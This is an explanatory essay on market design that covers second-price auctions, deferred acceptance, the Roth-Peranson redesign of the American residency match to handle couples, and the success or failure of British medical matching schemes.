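# The Economist as Engineer: What Market Design Practice Shows About the Weight of Incentive Theorems

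## What an incentive theorem says, and why market designers want more than theorems

Market design is the branch of economics that writes the rules of particular markets, such as how hospitals hire new doctors, how a government sells the right to use radio frequencies, and how a city assigns school places. Market designers often start from an incentive theorem, a proof that under stated assumptions participants do best by behaving in a certain way, usually by being honest about what they want. Economists who have built real markets value these proofs, but several have written that the proofs were only part of the job. How much weight to give such proofs now matters outside economics too. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can bid and apply under the same rules as people, and one proposed argument for the safety of advanced AI rests on an incentive theorem.

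The theory studies mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn participants' reports or bids into an allocation and, where there is money, into payments. In the general form Leonid Hurwicz gave the idea in 1960, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), participants send messages to a centre, and a rule known beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Participants know things the centre does not, and may gain by misstating them. Suppose the owner of a piano and a possible buyer each write down a price, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The owner gains by writing slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have made her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. The buyer writes less than it is worth to him for the same reason. If each one's value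 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then even in the best case they miss every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by less than 0.25.

In the piano sale, each side's best price depends on what it expects the other to do. Theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when each participant's choice is best given everyone else's. Some mechanisms allow a stronger result, in which a participant has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. A mechanism is strategy-proof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

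### Bidding what the item is worth

The standard example is the second-price auction, which Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed as a better way of handling sealed bids. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, write the claim of dominance as an inequality. If *u*(*b*, *others*) is what a bidder gains from bidding *b* against a given set of other bids, and *v* is what the item is worth to that bidder, then

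*u*(*v*, *others*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *others*) for every *b* and every set of other bids.

To prove this, let *m* be the highest bid among the others. A winner pays *m* and gains *v* − *m*, while a loser gains nothing. The bidder's bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect *m*. So the bidder wants to win when *v* is above *m* and lose when *v* is below it, and bidding exactly *v* achieves both. If *v* equals *m*, the bidder gains nothing either way.

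Three bidders, Dora, Emil and Fay, value a painting at 90, 70 and 40. If all three bid honestly, Dora wins, pays 70 and gains 20. She would get the same result with any other bid above 70, but if she bid 65, she would lose the painting to Emil and gain nothing. Emil could win only by bidding more than 90, and he would then pay 90 for a painting worth 70 to him.

None of them needs to know anything about the others, as they would in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Vickrey showed that if the values of *N* bidders in such an auction are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, the equilibrium is for each to bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value. With three bidders that is two thirds, so Dora would bid 60 and Emil about 47. But this bid is right for Dora only if she has the range right and the other two calculate their bids the same way. Vickrey thought it a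 merit of the second-price rule that bidders could skip these calculations, "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

### Matching applicants to hospitals

Prices do not determine who gets what in every market. A new doctor cares which hospital she works in, and the hospital cares which doctor it gets. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, Gale and Shapley (2013) proposed that an assignment in such a market should at least be stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they were given. If an assignment is unstable, such a pair has a reason to ignore it and make their own arrangement.

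They also gave a procedure for finding a stable matching, called deferred acceptance. One side applies in order of preference, and the other side holds the best applications it has received, committing to them only when there are no more applications. Here is a market with three applicants and three hospitals with one post each.

| Applicant | Ranks hospitals | Hospital | Ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
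| Ada | City, Lake, Hill | City | Ben, Ada, Cleo |
| Ben | Hill, Lake, City | Lake | Ada, Ben, Cleo |
| Cleo | City, Hill, Lake | Hill | Cleo, Ben, Ada |

In round one, Ada and Cleo apply to City, and Ben applies to Hill. City prefers Ada, so it holds her application and rejects Cleo. Hill holds Ben. In round two, Cleo applies to Hill, her next choice. Hill prefers her to Ben, so it holds her and rejects him. In round three, Ben applies to Lake, which has no one and holds him. No one has another application to make, so the holds become final: Ada goes to City, Ben to Lake and Cleo to Hill.

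This matching has to be stable. Ben would rather be at Hill, but he already applied there, and Hill turned him down for someone it prefers. The same is true of anyone who would rather be at another hospital, because a hospital only drops an applicant for one it prefers. Ben also lost nothing by trying Hill first, since Lake took him in round three on the same terms as it would have in round one.

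If the hospitals make the offers instead, City offers its post to Ben, Lake to Ada and Hill to Cleo. Every hospital gets its first choice, and the procedure stops there. This matching is also stable, although Ben is now at the hospital he likes least.

In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) lists four theorems about simple markets of this kind. A stable matching always exists, whatever the rankings. When applicants apply to hospitals, each applicant gets the best hospital they could have in any stable matching, while the hospitals get the stable matching they like least. The reverse holds when hospitals make the offers. Every stable matching places the same applicants and fills the same posts, and a hospital left with a vacancy in one stable matching gets the same people in all of them.

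The last of the four theorems is about honesty. When applicants apply to hospitals, reporting their true ranking is a dominant strategy for every applicant. When hospitals make the offers, honesty is not dominant for every applicant, but the only ones who can gain by misreporting are those who would have been matched differently under the applicant-led procedure (here Ada and Ben, but not Cleo). No procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty dominant for both sides.

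Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, proves the impossibility with two people on each side, and the argument also works for the market above. When everyone is honest, that market has exactly two stable matchings, and any stable mechanism must pick one of them. If it picks the one the applicants prefer, City can gain by listing only Ben, because the only matching that is stable for the submitted lists then gives it Ben, its first choice. If it picks the other, Ada can gain by listing only City, because the only stable matching then sends her there. Somebody gains by misreporting in either case, so a designer who insists on stability has to choose which side will have no incentive to lie.

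### What the proofs take for granted

Gale and Shapley wrote that they had entered "mathematical make-believe" by the time they reached the marriage version of their problem, though they thought some of the ideas might be useful in real college admissions. An incentive theorem describes a real market only to the extent that certain premises hold there, and the same five premises recur in every case.

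- The deployed rules are the modelled rules. Dora's honest bid is safe only if the second-highest bid comes from a real rival. Vickrey saw that a seller might use a "shill" to put in a late bid just under the top one, which at 89 would cost Dora an extra 19, and he wanted a trustworthy third party to hold the bids.
- Participants have only the modelled actions. In the model a bidder bids once, and an applicant submits one list. Roth recounts an Australian sale of satellite-television licences in which the next-highest bid won whenever a winner withdrew. One newcomer had entered the highest bid and a string of bids beneath it. It withdrew them one after another and bought two licences for far less than it had first offered.
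- Participants want what the model says they want. The bidder in Vickrey's proof knows what the item is worth to it and cares about nothing but its own gain. If Emil would also enjoy seeing Dora pay more, he has a reason to bid above 70. A doctor who needs a job in the same city as her husband has no ranking of single hospitals to report.
- Participants act alone. Vickrey wrote this condition into his argument. If Dora pays Emil to stay away, the price drops from 70 to 40 and the two of them have 30 to share. He also described how a winner and a corrupt selling agent might buy off the second bidder for the same purpose, and called it a serious disadvantage of his method if nobody could prevent it.
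- Participants find the best strategy. A proof that honesty is best is no evidence that people will notice. An applicant may leave a hospital off her list because she thinks it out of reach, although listing it would cost her nothing.

Roth sorts the complications of real markets into two kinds, and this list divides roughly the same way. Some come from the strategic environment, meaning the possible outcomes and the moves open to people. The others come from the people themselves, who may not be the simple maximisers of formal game theory even when the environment is simple.

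When one of a theorem's premises fails, the proof no longer applies to the market. The market may still work almost as well as before, or it may work very badly, and the proof cannot be used to predict which.

### Roth's case for engineering

In 1995 the body that runs the American medical residency match, which places new doctors in their first hospital posts, hired Roth to direct the match's redesign. His 2002 paper draws on that work and on the American spectrum auctions. Its thesis is that designing a market brings "a responsibility for detail". A theorist who wants to understand how markets work in general may set complications aside, but a designer has to deal with all of them, including those that no theorem covers.

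His main comparison is with bridges. The simple model of a suspension bridge, in which gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid, is elegant and general. But a builder also has to consider metallurgy, soil, and the sideways push of wind and water, and can often study these only with physical or computational models. Engineers kept the simple model and learned how these complications interact with it, which let them build longer and stronger bridges.

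The history of surgery is a warning against separating practice from science. The Hippocratic oath forbade physicians to practise surgery, and in England it was left to a barbers' company, from which it did not fully separate until 1745. Barbers were a reasonable choice, since they knew how to keep a blade sharp and stop bleeding. But surgery improved once it was connected to medicine and biology, which also gained from it. Roth expected computer programmers to design many internet-age markets, and he wanted economists to report their own designs in enough detail for knowledge to build up.

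Roth argues that experiments and computation naturally complement game theory in design work. In the laboratory, researchers can change one rule while holding everything else constant, and can observe how people behave when a market is new to them and after they have practiced. With computation, researchers can analyze games too complex to solve on paper and apply new rules to records from past years.

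None of the theorems in Roth's own book on matching applied directly to the residency match, because they all concerned simpler markets. The only theoretical parts of the book that applied were the counterexamples, which warned that things could sometimes go wrong. Roth writes that the theory lacked "a sense of magnitudes", meaning how often the problems would arise and how much they would matter. The simple theory turned out to be a surprisingly good guide, but Roth learned that from data and computation and could not have learned it from the theorems.

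Other cases have gone less smoothly. In *Market Design*, McMillan describes governments that switched to uniform-price bond auctions, in which every winner pays the same market-clearing price. They relied on the theory of single-item auctions, where a second-price rule makes bidders less cautious. But a buyer of many bonds has a reason to bid low, because one of its own bids may set the price of everything it buys. A uniform-price auction may therefore earn more or less than the kind it replaced. McMillan concludes that anyone who uses theory in policy has to extrapolate, and sometimes has to extrapolate too far.

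Simple models can still be useful to market designers. In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2021), who helped design the spectrum auctions, defends unrealistic assumptions. He argues that auctions take place in such an almost infinite variety of settings that no single set of realistic assumptions would fit them all, and that a well-chosen simplification clears away the "dust and smoke" that hides the forces at work. He adds that designers must then adapt their rules to withstand the complications the model left out, and he concedes that some of the guidance from the early models was off point.

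Duflo (2017), in *The Economist as Plumber*, goes further than Roth. She distinguishes the engineer, who knows or assumes which features of a situation matter and designs for them, from the plumber, who installs the machine without knowing which details will matter, then watches what happens and adjusts it. In Tangiers in 2007, a water company offered poor households interest-free loans for a connection at home. Fewer than 10% took one, largely because applying meant taking supporting documents to the municipal office. When researchers visited randomly chosen households, photocopied their documents and delivered them to the office, 69% took the loan. An economist checking the terms of the loan would have found little wrong with them. Van Basshuysen (2020), in *How to Build an Institution*, finds that the residency match involved the work of theorist, engineer and plumber, and argues that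 a design process without any one of them is likely to produce an unreliable institution.

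## The redesign of the American medical residency match

American hospitals began taking on new medical graduates as interns around 1900, and for decades each hospital made its own offers. Hospitals competed for the best students by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, as Roth recounts, students were accepting posts two years before they graduated. Hospitals knew little at that stage about how these students would perform, and the students had seen too little clinical medicine to know what they wanted to do. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to hold back transcripts and references until a fixed date. This stopped offers from moving earlier, but students who held one offer while on the waiting list for a better one now wanted to delay their answers as long as possible. Waiting lists therefore hardly moved until the deadline, when people made hurried decisions that they often regretted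 and sometimes went back on.

After several years of adjusting the deadlines, the profession set up a central clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Students and hospitals still interviewed each other freely, but then each submitted a ranking, and an algorithm used the rankings to match them. The organisers soon dropped their first algorithm because it gave people bad incentives. With the second, which they used from 1951, the match filled over 95% of posts every year into the 1970s. Roth showed in 1984 that this second algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers, a procedure Gale and Shapley published in 1962, eleven years after the doctors began using it.

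Confidence in the match collapsed in the mid-1990s. In a 1995 exchange in *Academic Medicine*, critics complained that the algorithm favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. For simple markets, the theory supports both complaints. The American Medical Student Association and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen group called for a new algorithm or better advice to applicants, and medical school advisers reported that students were discussing how to rank programmes strategically. The market had failed once before, and the NRMP's board took the reports seriously. That autumn it hired Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one. He worked with Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services in Toronto, and *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson 1999) describes their work.

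### How one couple can break the market

The 1951 algorithm assumed that each applicant was looking for a job independently. By the 1970s a growing number of married couples were graduating together and wanted two jobs in the same city, and many of them made their own arrangements outside the match. The NRMP first responded by having each couple name a "leading member". It matched that person as usual, removed distant jobs from the partner's list, and then matched the partner. But a couple whose first choice was two particular jobs in Boston and whose second was two in New York could end up with one excellent job and one poor one, both in Boston. As Roth points out, one spouse's poor job makes both unhappy, so the couple would call the New York hospitals, which might well prefer them to the doctors they had been matched with. In 1983 the NRMP began letting couples rank pairs of jobs instead,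 and couples returned to the match.

Lists of pairs describe what couples want, but they undermine deferred acceptance. Suppose the earlier example with Ada, Ben and Cleo and the hospitals City, Lake and Hill is unchanged, except that Ada and Ben have married and will accept only one pair of posts, Ada at City and Ben at Hill, their individual first choices. Cleo still ranks City first, then Hill, then Lake. City prefers Ada to Cleo, and Hill prefers Cleo to Ben.

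Ada and Ben apply as a couple, Ada to City and Ben to Hill, and Cleo applies to City. City holds Ada and rejects Cleo, who then applies to Hill. Hill takes her and rejects Ben. Ada won't work at City unless Ben is at Hill, so she withdraws. City now has no applicant for its post, and it has just rejected Cleo, who would still rather work there than at Hill. In a market of single people, a hospital never has reason to regret a rejection, but here City lost the applicant it preferred because Hill rejected her partner.

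No other procedure could do better, because this market has no stable matching. If Cleo is at City, Ada and Ben can take their pair, since City prefers Ada to her and Hill has room for Ben. If Cleo is at Hill, City is empty and she prefers it. If she is at Lake or has no job, she can move to Hill when Ada and Ben have their pair, because Hill prefers her to Ben, and to City when they don't.

In the 1990s about 1,000 of the 20,000 or more applicants each year belonged to couples. Roughly one applicant in ten wanted a second-year post together with a first-year post that would prepare for it. Some residency programmes passed their unfilled posts to another programme, and a handful would take only an even number of residents. With features like these, a stable matching may not exist. Even when stable matchings exist, there may be none that is best for all applicants, and some applicants may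 get a post in one but not in another. Honest reporting is also not certain to be best for applicants, whichever side makes the offers. Roth had pointed out in 1984, as an observer, that a market with couples may have no stable matching, but as the designer he needed an algorithm that would work well without a theorem to guarantee it.

### Resolving one instability at a time

The Roth-Peranson algorithm grew out of earlier work by Roth and John Vande Vate on repairing unstable matchings. The repair process starts from any matching, finds an applicant and a hospital that prefer each other to their current matches, pairs them, and repeats. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had noticed in 1976 that this process can cycle forever. Roth and Vande Vate proved in 1990 that in a simple market some order of repairs always leads to a stable matching. The new algorithm extends the idea to couples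 and always has applicants propose to hospitals.

1. All posts start empty, and the algorithm admits one applicant or one couple at a time.
2. The newcomer applies down their list from the top until they reach a hospital that has a vacancy or prefers them to someone it is holding. A couple applies down its list of pairs, and both hospitals have to agree.
3. Anyone who loses a place continues down their own list and may displace someone else. A couple can displace two people at once, in which case the algorithm deals with one of them immediately and puts the other on a list of people waiting, called the applicant stack.
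4. If the person who loses a place belongs to a couple, the partner has to give up their post too. The partner's hospital goes on a second list, the hospital stack, because it may have turned away someone it would now like to have.
5. Once the applicant stack is empty, the algorithm takes a hospital from the hospital stack. It finds every applicant who would rather be at that hospital and whom the hospital would rather have than its present match or an empty post. They all go on the applicant stack and start again from the top of their lists.
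6. When both stacks are empty, the matching is stable for everyone admitted so far, and the algorithm admits the next newcomer. After the last one, it deals with the requests for even numbers and the transfers of unfilled posts, using the stacks again where these changes disturb someone.

Deferred acceptance goes through each list only once, but step 5 lets applicants like Cleo try again at a hospital that has already rejected them. This can't help in Cleo's own market. She goes back to City, which leaves Hill empty, so Ada and Ben take their pair of posts again and Cleo is again without one. She moves to Hill, Ben loses his place, Ada leaves City, and the cycle starts over. Roth and Peranson therefore planned for loop detectors, which log who has left which post and flag a loop when the same entries keep coming up.

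The order in which applicants enter doesn't matter in a simple market, but it can matter when there are couples. Suppose a fourth applicant, Dev, ranks Hill first and Hill ranks him first. If Ada, Ben and Cleo enter before him, the algorithm runs into the cycle. If Cleo and Dev enter first, they take City and Hill. Hill then rejects Ben, so the couple's application fails and the algorithm avoids the cycle.

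### Three uses of computation

The designers couldn't work out from theory which order to choose or how much the choice mattered. They first used computation to settle such details of the algorithm. They took the lists people had actually submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995 and reran those matches with couples entering first, last or mixed in with everyone else, and with other parts of the order reversed. In two thirds of the runs nobody's match changed, and in most of the others only two applicants got a different match. Overall, the order altered about 1 match in 10,000, and it didn't favour any group.

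The order in which applicants entered the algorithm affected how often it got caught in loops. In one run on the 1994 lists, with couples and single applicants mixed together, it hit 148 loops. When couples entered last and everything else stayed the same, it hit none, so the designers put couples last. They could also have escaped some kinds of loop by processing people in random order, but they wanted anyone with the same lists to be able to reproduce the result exactly.

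Every version of the algorithm that Roth and Peranson tried found a stable matching in every year. The NRMP had also found one each year since at least the mid-1970s. Roth and Peranson could not rule out a future failure, but they had good evidence that failures would be rare.

They also used computation to measure how much the choice between the old and new algorithms mattered to applicants. The table gives the results for the five years they studied. The last two rows are upper limits on the number of applicants who could have gained by submitting a shortened list.

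| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,071 | 20,916 | 22,353 | 22,937 | 24,749 |
| Matched differently by the new algorithm | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Of these, better off | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Of these, worse off | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Could gain by shortening, old algorithm | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Could gain by shortening, new algorithm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

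The profession had been divided over whether applicants or hospitals should make the offers, but the choice affected only about one applicant in a thousand. Some of those applicants did worse when applicants made the offers, which could not have happened in a simple market, so the complications did have an effect. For instance, an applicant who moves up to a better second-year post may now need a first-year post to go with it and so displace someone else. Different stable matchings also employed different people, as the counterexamples had shown was possible, but this affected only two of the more than 100,000 applicants in the five years.

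These small numbers might have come from a quirk in how the software handled couples and linked posts. To check, Roth and Peranson ran it on the thoracic surgery match, which had fewer than 200 posts and no such complications, so the theorems applied exactly. The results agreed with the theorems, and over five years the choice of algorithm affected only four applicants.

The change would affect few people, but it could matter a great deal to them. Before the decision, many argued that a hospital might see little difference between its 7th and 17th choices, while an applicant would clearly prefer Seattle to Miami or the reverse. Student organisations lobbied hard for the applicant-led version. According to the numbers, hospitals as a group would lose almost nothing under it, so the fight that many had expected never took place. The NRMP's board voted unanimously for the new algorithm in May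 1997, and it was first used in the March 1998 match.

The designers wanted to know how many applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences, but no computer could try every false list for every applicant. They used a shortcut from the theory of simple markets. When hospitals make the offers, any applicant who can gain by a false list can gain as much by cutting her true list short, as Ada did when she listed only City. Turning down a post she would otherwise have held sets off a chain of new offers, which may end with a better offer to her. Roth and Peranson checked that the shortcut was nearly valid in the real match by deleting every post ranked below the one each applicant had received. This could have no effect in a simple market, and in the real match it changed the results for only 4 of more than 60,000 applicants.

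They then cut every matched applicant's list just above the post he or she had received. For the old algorithm in 1987, this shortened 16,117 lists. Most of these applicants ended up with no post, but 4,324 got a better one. Many of the 4,324 had gained only because someone else's shortened list had freed a place, so the researchers restored the lists of those who hadn't gained and ran the match again. This time 1,894 gained. After twelve rounds 12 applicants were left, which is an upper limit on how many could have gained by shortening their own lists. Hospitals had slightly more room to manipulate. The same method showed that up to 36 of about 3,700 programmes could have gained from shortening their lists under the new algorithm in 1995, and a closer check reduced this to 22. Fewer than 1% of programmes could have gained by hiding some of their posts.

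### Whether the submitted lists were honest

All of these calculations treated the submitted lists as people's true rankings. If applicants had already been gaming the match, the lists would be misleading. Ada's shortened list, for example, hides one of the market's two stable matchings, so a researcher with only the lists would see no opportunity for manipulation, because Ada had already taken it. If many people in the real match had done the same, they might in time have submitted quite different lists under a new algorithm, and the estimate of one in a thousand would have been worthless.

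In their third use of computation, Roth and Peranson addressed this worry by generating thousands of simple random markets without couples. The computer created the rankings, so the true ones were known. When everyone ranked everyone on the other side and tastes were unrelated, over 90% of applicants in a market with 1,000 applicants and 1,000 posts got a different post depending on which side made the offers in the algorithm.

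But in the real match, applicants and hospitals rank only those they have interviewed, and most applicants listed fewer than 15 programmes. When the researchers limited each simulated applicant to 15 hospitals in a market of more than 10,000, the proportion who got different posts fell below 0.1%, as it had in the real data. Real applicants also tend to agree about which hospitals are best, which should make the proportion smaller still. Because the simulated lists were all honest, widespread gaming was not needed to explain the real data.

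The simulations start after the interviews are over, so they don't rule out that applicants choose strategically where to apply. They also don't show that any particular applicant told the truth. Roth and Peranson limit their conclusion to the stage of making and accepting offers, and say it depends on interviews being costly. If everyone could interview everywhere, there would be plenty to gain from submitting a false list.

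The NRMP could now clearly advise applicants to rank hospitals honestly, although it had no proof that honesty was a dominant strategy. About one applicant in a thousand might have gained from a false list, but she would have needed to know a great deal about other people's lists to tell that she was the one. An applicant who guessed wrong and cut her list one hospital too short would end the match without a job. Honest reporting was therefore the sensible choice given the information applicants really have. The advice would have been weaker for an applicant who had seen all the lists, because she could have worked out whether a false one would help her.

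### The theorems that came afterwards

Roth and Peranson had measured an effect but left its proof as an open problem. Immorlica and Mahdian (2003), in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, solved it for markets in which each participant has one partner. They assumed that people on one side list a fixed number of partners, however large the market becomes, and draw these names at random from a distribution that may heavily favour some partners. They showed that as the market grows, the share of participants with more than one possible partner in stable matchings goes to zero. Someone with only one such partner gets the same result whichever side makes the offers. They also showed that when participants don't know each other's rankings and everyone else is honest, the proportion by which anyone can expect to gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

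Hospitals usually have several posts to fill, and reporting their preferences truthfully is not a dominant strategy for them even under the applicant-led procedure. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, found that in this case too, under regularity conditions, the share of participants who can gain by misreporting goes to zero as the market grows.

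Neither result covers couples. Kojima, Pathak and Roth, in *Matching with Couples* (2013), proved that a stable matching is very likely to exist in a large market if couples are relatively few and preference lists are short enough for the market's size. The mechanism in their 2010 working paper finds such a matching with high probability, and honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium under it. They compared the theory with the job market for psychologists, which also has couples, and found that a stable matching existed in every year for which they had data.

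Roth (2013) gives the intuition in *Matching with couples in large markets*. When a couple displaces a single applicant, she applies elsewhere and may displace someone else, who does the same. This chain causes trouble when it returns to one of the couple's own hospitals. Cleo's market was so small that this happened at once. City turned her away, and the next hospital on her list was the one holding Ben. In a large market with enough unfilled posts, the chain is more likely to end at one of them.

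*Matching with Couples Revisited* (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2010) examines how many couples a market can accommodate. In its model, there are more posts than applicants, and the number of couples can grow almost as fast as the market, at a rate of up to *n* to the power 1 − *ε*, where *n* is the number of single applicants and *ε* is any fixed number between 0 and 1. With *ε* at 0.1, a market that grows a thousandfold can have about 500 times as many couples. The paper also proves that spare posts are essential if lists are long. With *n* − 1 single applicants, one couple and *n* hospitals with one post each, there is a set of hospital rankings for which no stable matching exists, however large *n* is.

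These theorems explain why the 1998 design worked, but they fit the match only loosely. They describe a market that grows without limit and give no figure for a market of 20,000. They also assume that couples become an ever smaller share of the market as it grows, while in the real match the share has stayed near 5% of applicants. Simulations in *Exploring Strategy-Proofness, Uniqueness, and Pareto Optimality for the Stable Matching Problem* (2015) suggest that the share matters. With a market size of 20,000 and 20% couples, only half of the randomly drawn markets had exactly one stable matching.

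Nguyen and Vohra's 2018 theorem needs no assumption about market size or randomness. As stated in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), it guarantees a stable matching in any market with couples if the designer may adjust the number of posts slightly. Each hospital gains or loses at most two posts, and the total never falls but may rise by up to four. In Cleo's market, a second post at Hill would be enough, because Hill could then employ both Ben and Cleo while Ada went to City.

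### The match in 2026

The NRMP still uses the Roth-Peranson algorithm. The 2026 match was the largest in the program's 74-year history, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). The NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) lists 44,344 posts, 53,373 registered applicants and 48,050 who submitted rankings. The 1,258 couples made up about 5% of the people submitting rankings, compared with 4% in 1996, and 93.0% of them matched. The market is about twice as large as it was when Roth and Peranson studied it, which should make a stable matching easier to find. But it also has less slack, with about 6% of posts unfilled in 2026 compared with about 16% in 1996.

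The matching algorithm doesn't cover the earlier stage of applications and interviews. Roth (2026) writes in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* that the match has successfully handled congestion in offers and acceptances, but that electronic application systems have now produced congestion in this earlier stage. These systems have also led to lawsuits, including one by a physician who accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) of running the application service as a monopoly and overcharging applicants.

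A larger dispute concerns the match itself. In the theory, hospitals set pay and other terms beforehand, and applicants consider them when ranking hospitals. The NRMP's rules help keep the real market close to that model. They forbid hospitals and applicants to commit themselves before the match and bind both to its result. An applicant who backs out can be barred from future matches for one to three years, or permanently. Critics object that these rules leave residents no chance to bargain. In 2002 residents brought a class action claiming that the match held down their pay. A federal court let most of the case go ahead in February 2004, but two months later Congress exempted the match from antitrust law in a rider to a pensions bill.

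The House Judiciary Committee staff report *Medical Mis-Match* (2026) calls on Congress to consider repealing the match's antitrust exemption. It says that residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half the median wage of a nurse practitioner, and that over 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same salary. These figures show that residents' pay is low and uniform, but not how much of this is due to the match, because they don't compare residents hired through it with similar residents hired without it. The NRMP (2025) had already written in a December letter to the community it serves that the subcommittee's inquiry rested on "significant misunderstandings". Witnesses at a May 2025 hearing were also divided. According to the AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, critics said the match restricts residents' wages and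 mobility, while others warned that getting rid of it could bring disorder and unfairness.

In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to repeal the exemption, and Representative Victoria Spartz introduced a companion bill in the House. Lee's bill would leave the match in place but allow residents to challenge it in court under the antitrust laws (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*, 2026).

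## Why some British medical matching schemes failed and others lasted

Before Roth replaced the American algorithm, he needed to know why it had worked. It may have worked because it produced stable matchings. But any central clearinghouse would have ended the waiting lists and hurried decisions, so perhaps almost any algorithm would have worked. Roth could not separate these explanations using the American record, but he could using Britain's, because several regions of its National Health Service had set up clearinghouses for the same kind of job at about the same time with different algorithms.

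Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, reconstructed the history of these schemes from medical journals and letters from deans and doctors. A new British doctor needed two six-month posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, under senior doctors called consultants. As in America, consultants had begun promising posts to students long before they graduated. The regions looked to the American match as a model, but nobody yet knew that the choice of algorithm mattered. They introduced over a dozen schemes, and most soon failed.

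Roth obtained exact rules for seven of the schemes. In an eighth, at Sheffield, a committee did the matching, apparently using a method similar to Edinburgh's first. The last column of the table shows the schemes' status when Roth listed them again in 2002.

| Scheme | Began | Method | Always stable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 1966 | Product of the two rankings | No | Failed twice, abandoned for good around 1981 |
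| Newcastle | 1967 | Product of the two rankings | No | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Edinburgh | 1967 | Consultants' rankings first | No | Replaced around 1969 |
| Sheffield | Unknown | Probably students' rankings first | No | Abandoned |
| Edinburgh | 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | Still in use |
| Cardiff | About 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Yes, except while an extra rule applied | Still in use |
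| London Hospital | 1973 | Highest total score | No | Still in use |
| Cambridge | 1978 | Highest total score | No | Still in use |

### Multiplying the rankings

For every possible match, Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the student's ranking of the consultant by the consultant's ranking of the student. The computer made the matches with the lowest product first and worked upwards. Here are the products for the original market of Ada, Ben and Cleo, in which Ada and Ben are not a couple. The applicant's ranking of the hospital comes first in each cell.

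| | City | Lake | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Ben | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Cleo | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Four pairs have a product of 2. Newcastle initially broke ties in the student's favour, so Ada gets City and Ben gets Hill, their first choices, and Cleo is left with Lake. But Cleo prefers Hill to Lake, and Hill prefers her to Ben, so the matching is unstable. Birmingham broke ties the other way, which gives a stable matching here but not in every market. In an example of Roth's with six students and six consultants, one student and one consultant rank each other third, yet under either scheme both end up with their sixth choice.

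If Cleo moves Hill to the top of her list, the product falls to 1 and the computer pairs them before it considers anyone else. She can be sure of this only if she knows that Hill ranks her first, so she and the consultant both have a reason to talk before the lists are due.

Each such deal makes the scheme worse for people who haven't made one. Suppose a consultant's three favourite students have promised themselves to others, and the student he ranks fourth has also lost her three favourite consultants. Each is now the best match the other can get. But if they honestly rank each other fourth, the product of their rankings is 16, and the computer will first give him a student he ranks fifteenth if that student ranks him first, a product of only 15. He would have done better to approach his fourth choice in advance.

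Much the same happened in Newcastle. Its postgraduate dean told Roth that shortly before the scheme ended, students and consultants in up to 80% of cases used the computer only to indicate a first preference, registering deals they had already made. Consultants who kept to the rules often found nobody left to appoint.

The dean attributed the failure to a shortage of graduates. The region had 202 posts and at most 130 local graduates a year, so consultants in outlying hospitals were anxious to sign someone early. The shortage surely added to the pressure to sign early, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Cardiff also regularly had more posts than local graduates and its scheme survived.

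### Why the other schemes lasted

Edinburgh is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the field record, because the same city dropped an unstable scheme and kept a stable one, but it is also the case where Roth could learn least about why the earlier scheme ended. H.R.A. Townsend, a neurophysiologist who worked part-time in the university's department of machine intelligence, designed the new scheme by adapting Gale and Shapley's procedure. Two people could still guarantee a match by listing each other first, but no pair could both gain by doing so if everyone else waited and ranked honestly.

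The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes lacked some of the simple theory's guarantees. Because each doctor needed two posts, a large group could sometimes gain by rearranging its jobs even when no single student and consultant could. For some years Cardiff also limited each student to one post at the teaching hospital, and under that rule a stable matching may not exist. As far as Roth could tell, instabilities were rare there, and nobody could have predicted them. He concluded that people take part in a clearinghouse when profitable deals outside it are rare and hard to find, or need many people to agree. A formal proof of stability is one way to establish that such deals are unlikely, but Cardiff's scheme worked for a time without one.

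The London Hospital and Cambridge schemes are harder to explain. The London scheme gave each match points for how highly the two people ranked each other (initially 20 for a first choice, then 14, 9 and 5) and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the matching with the highest total. This could separate two people who ranked each other first. In another of Roth's examples, keeping such a pair together earns 40 points, but the remaining student and consultant rank each other last and add 18, for a total of 58. Splitting the pair gives two matches worth 34 each, for a total of 68, so the computer splits it.

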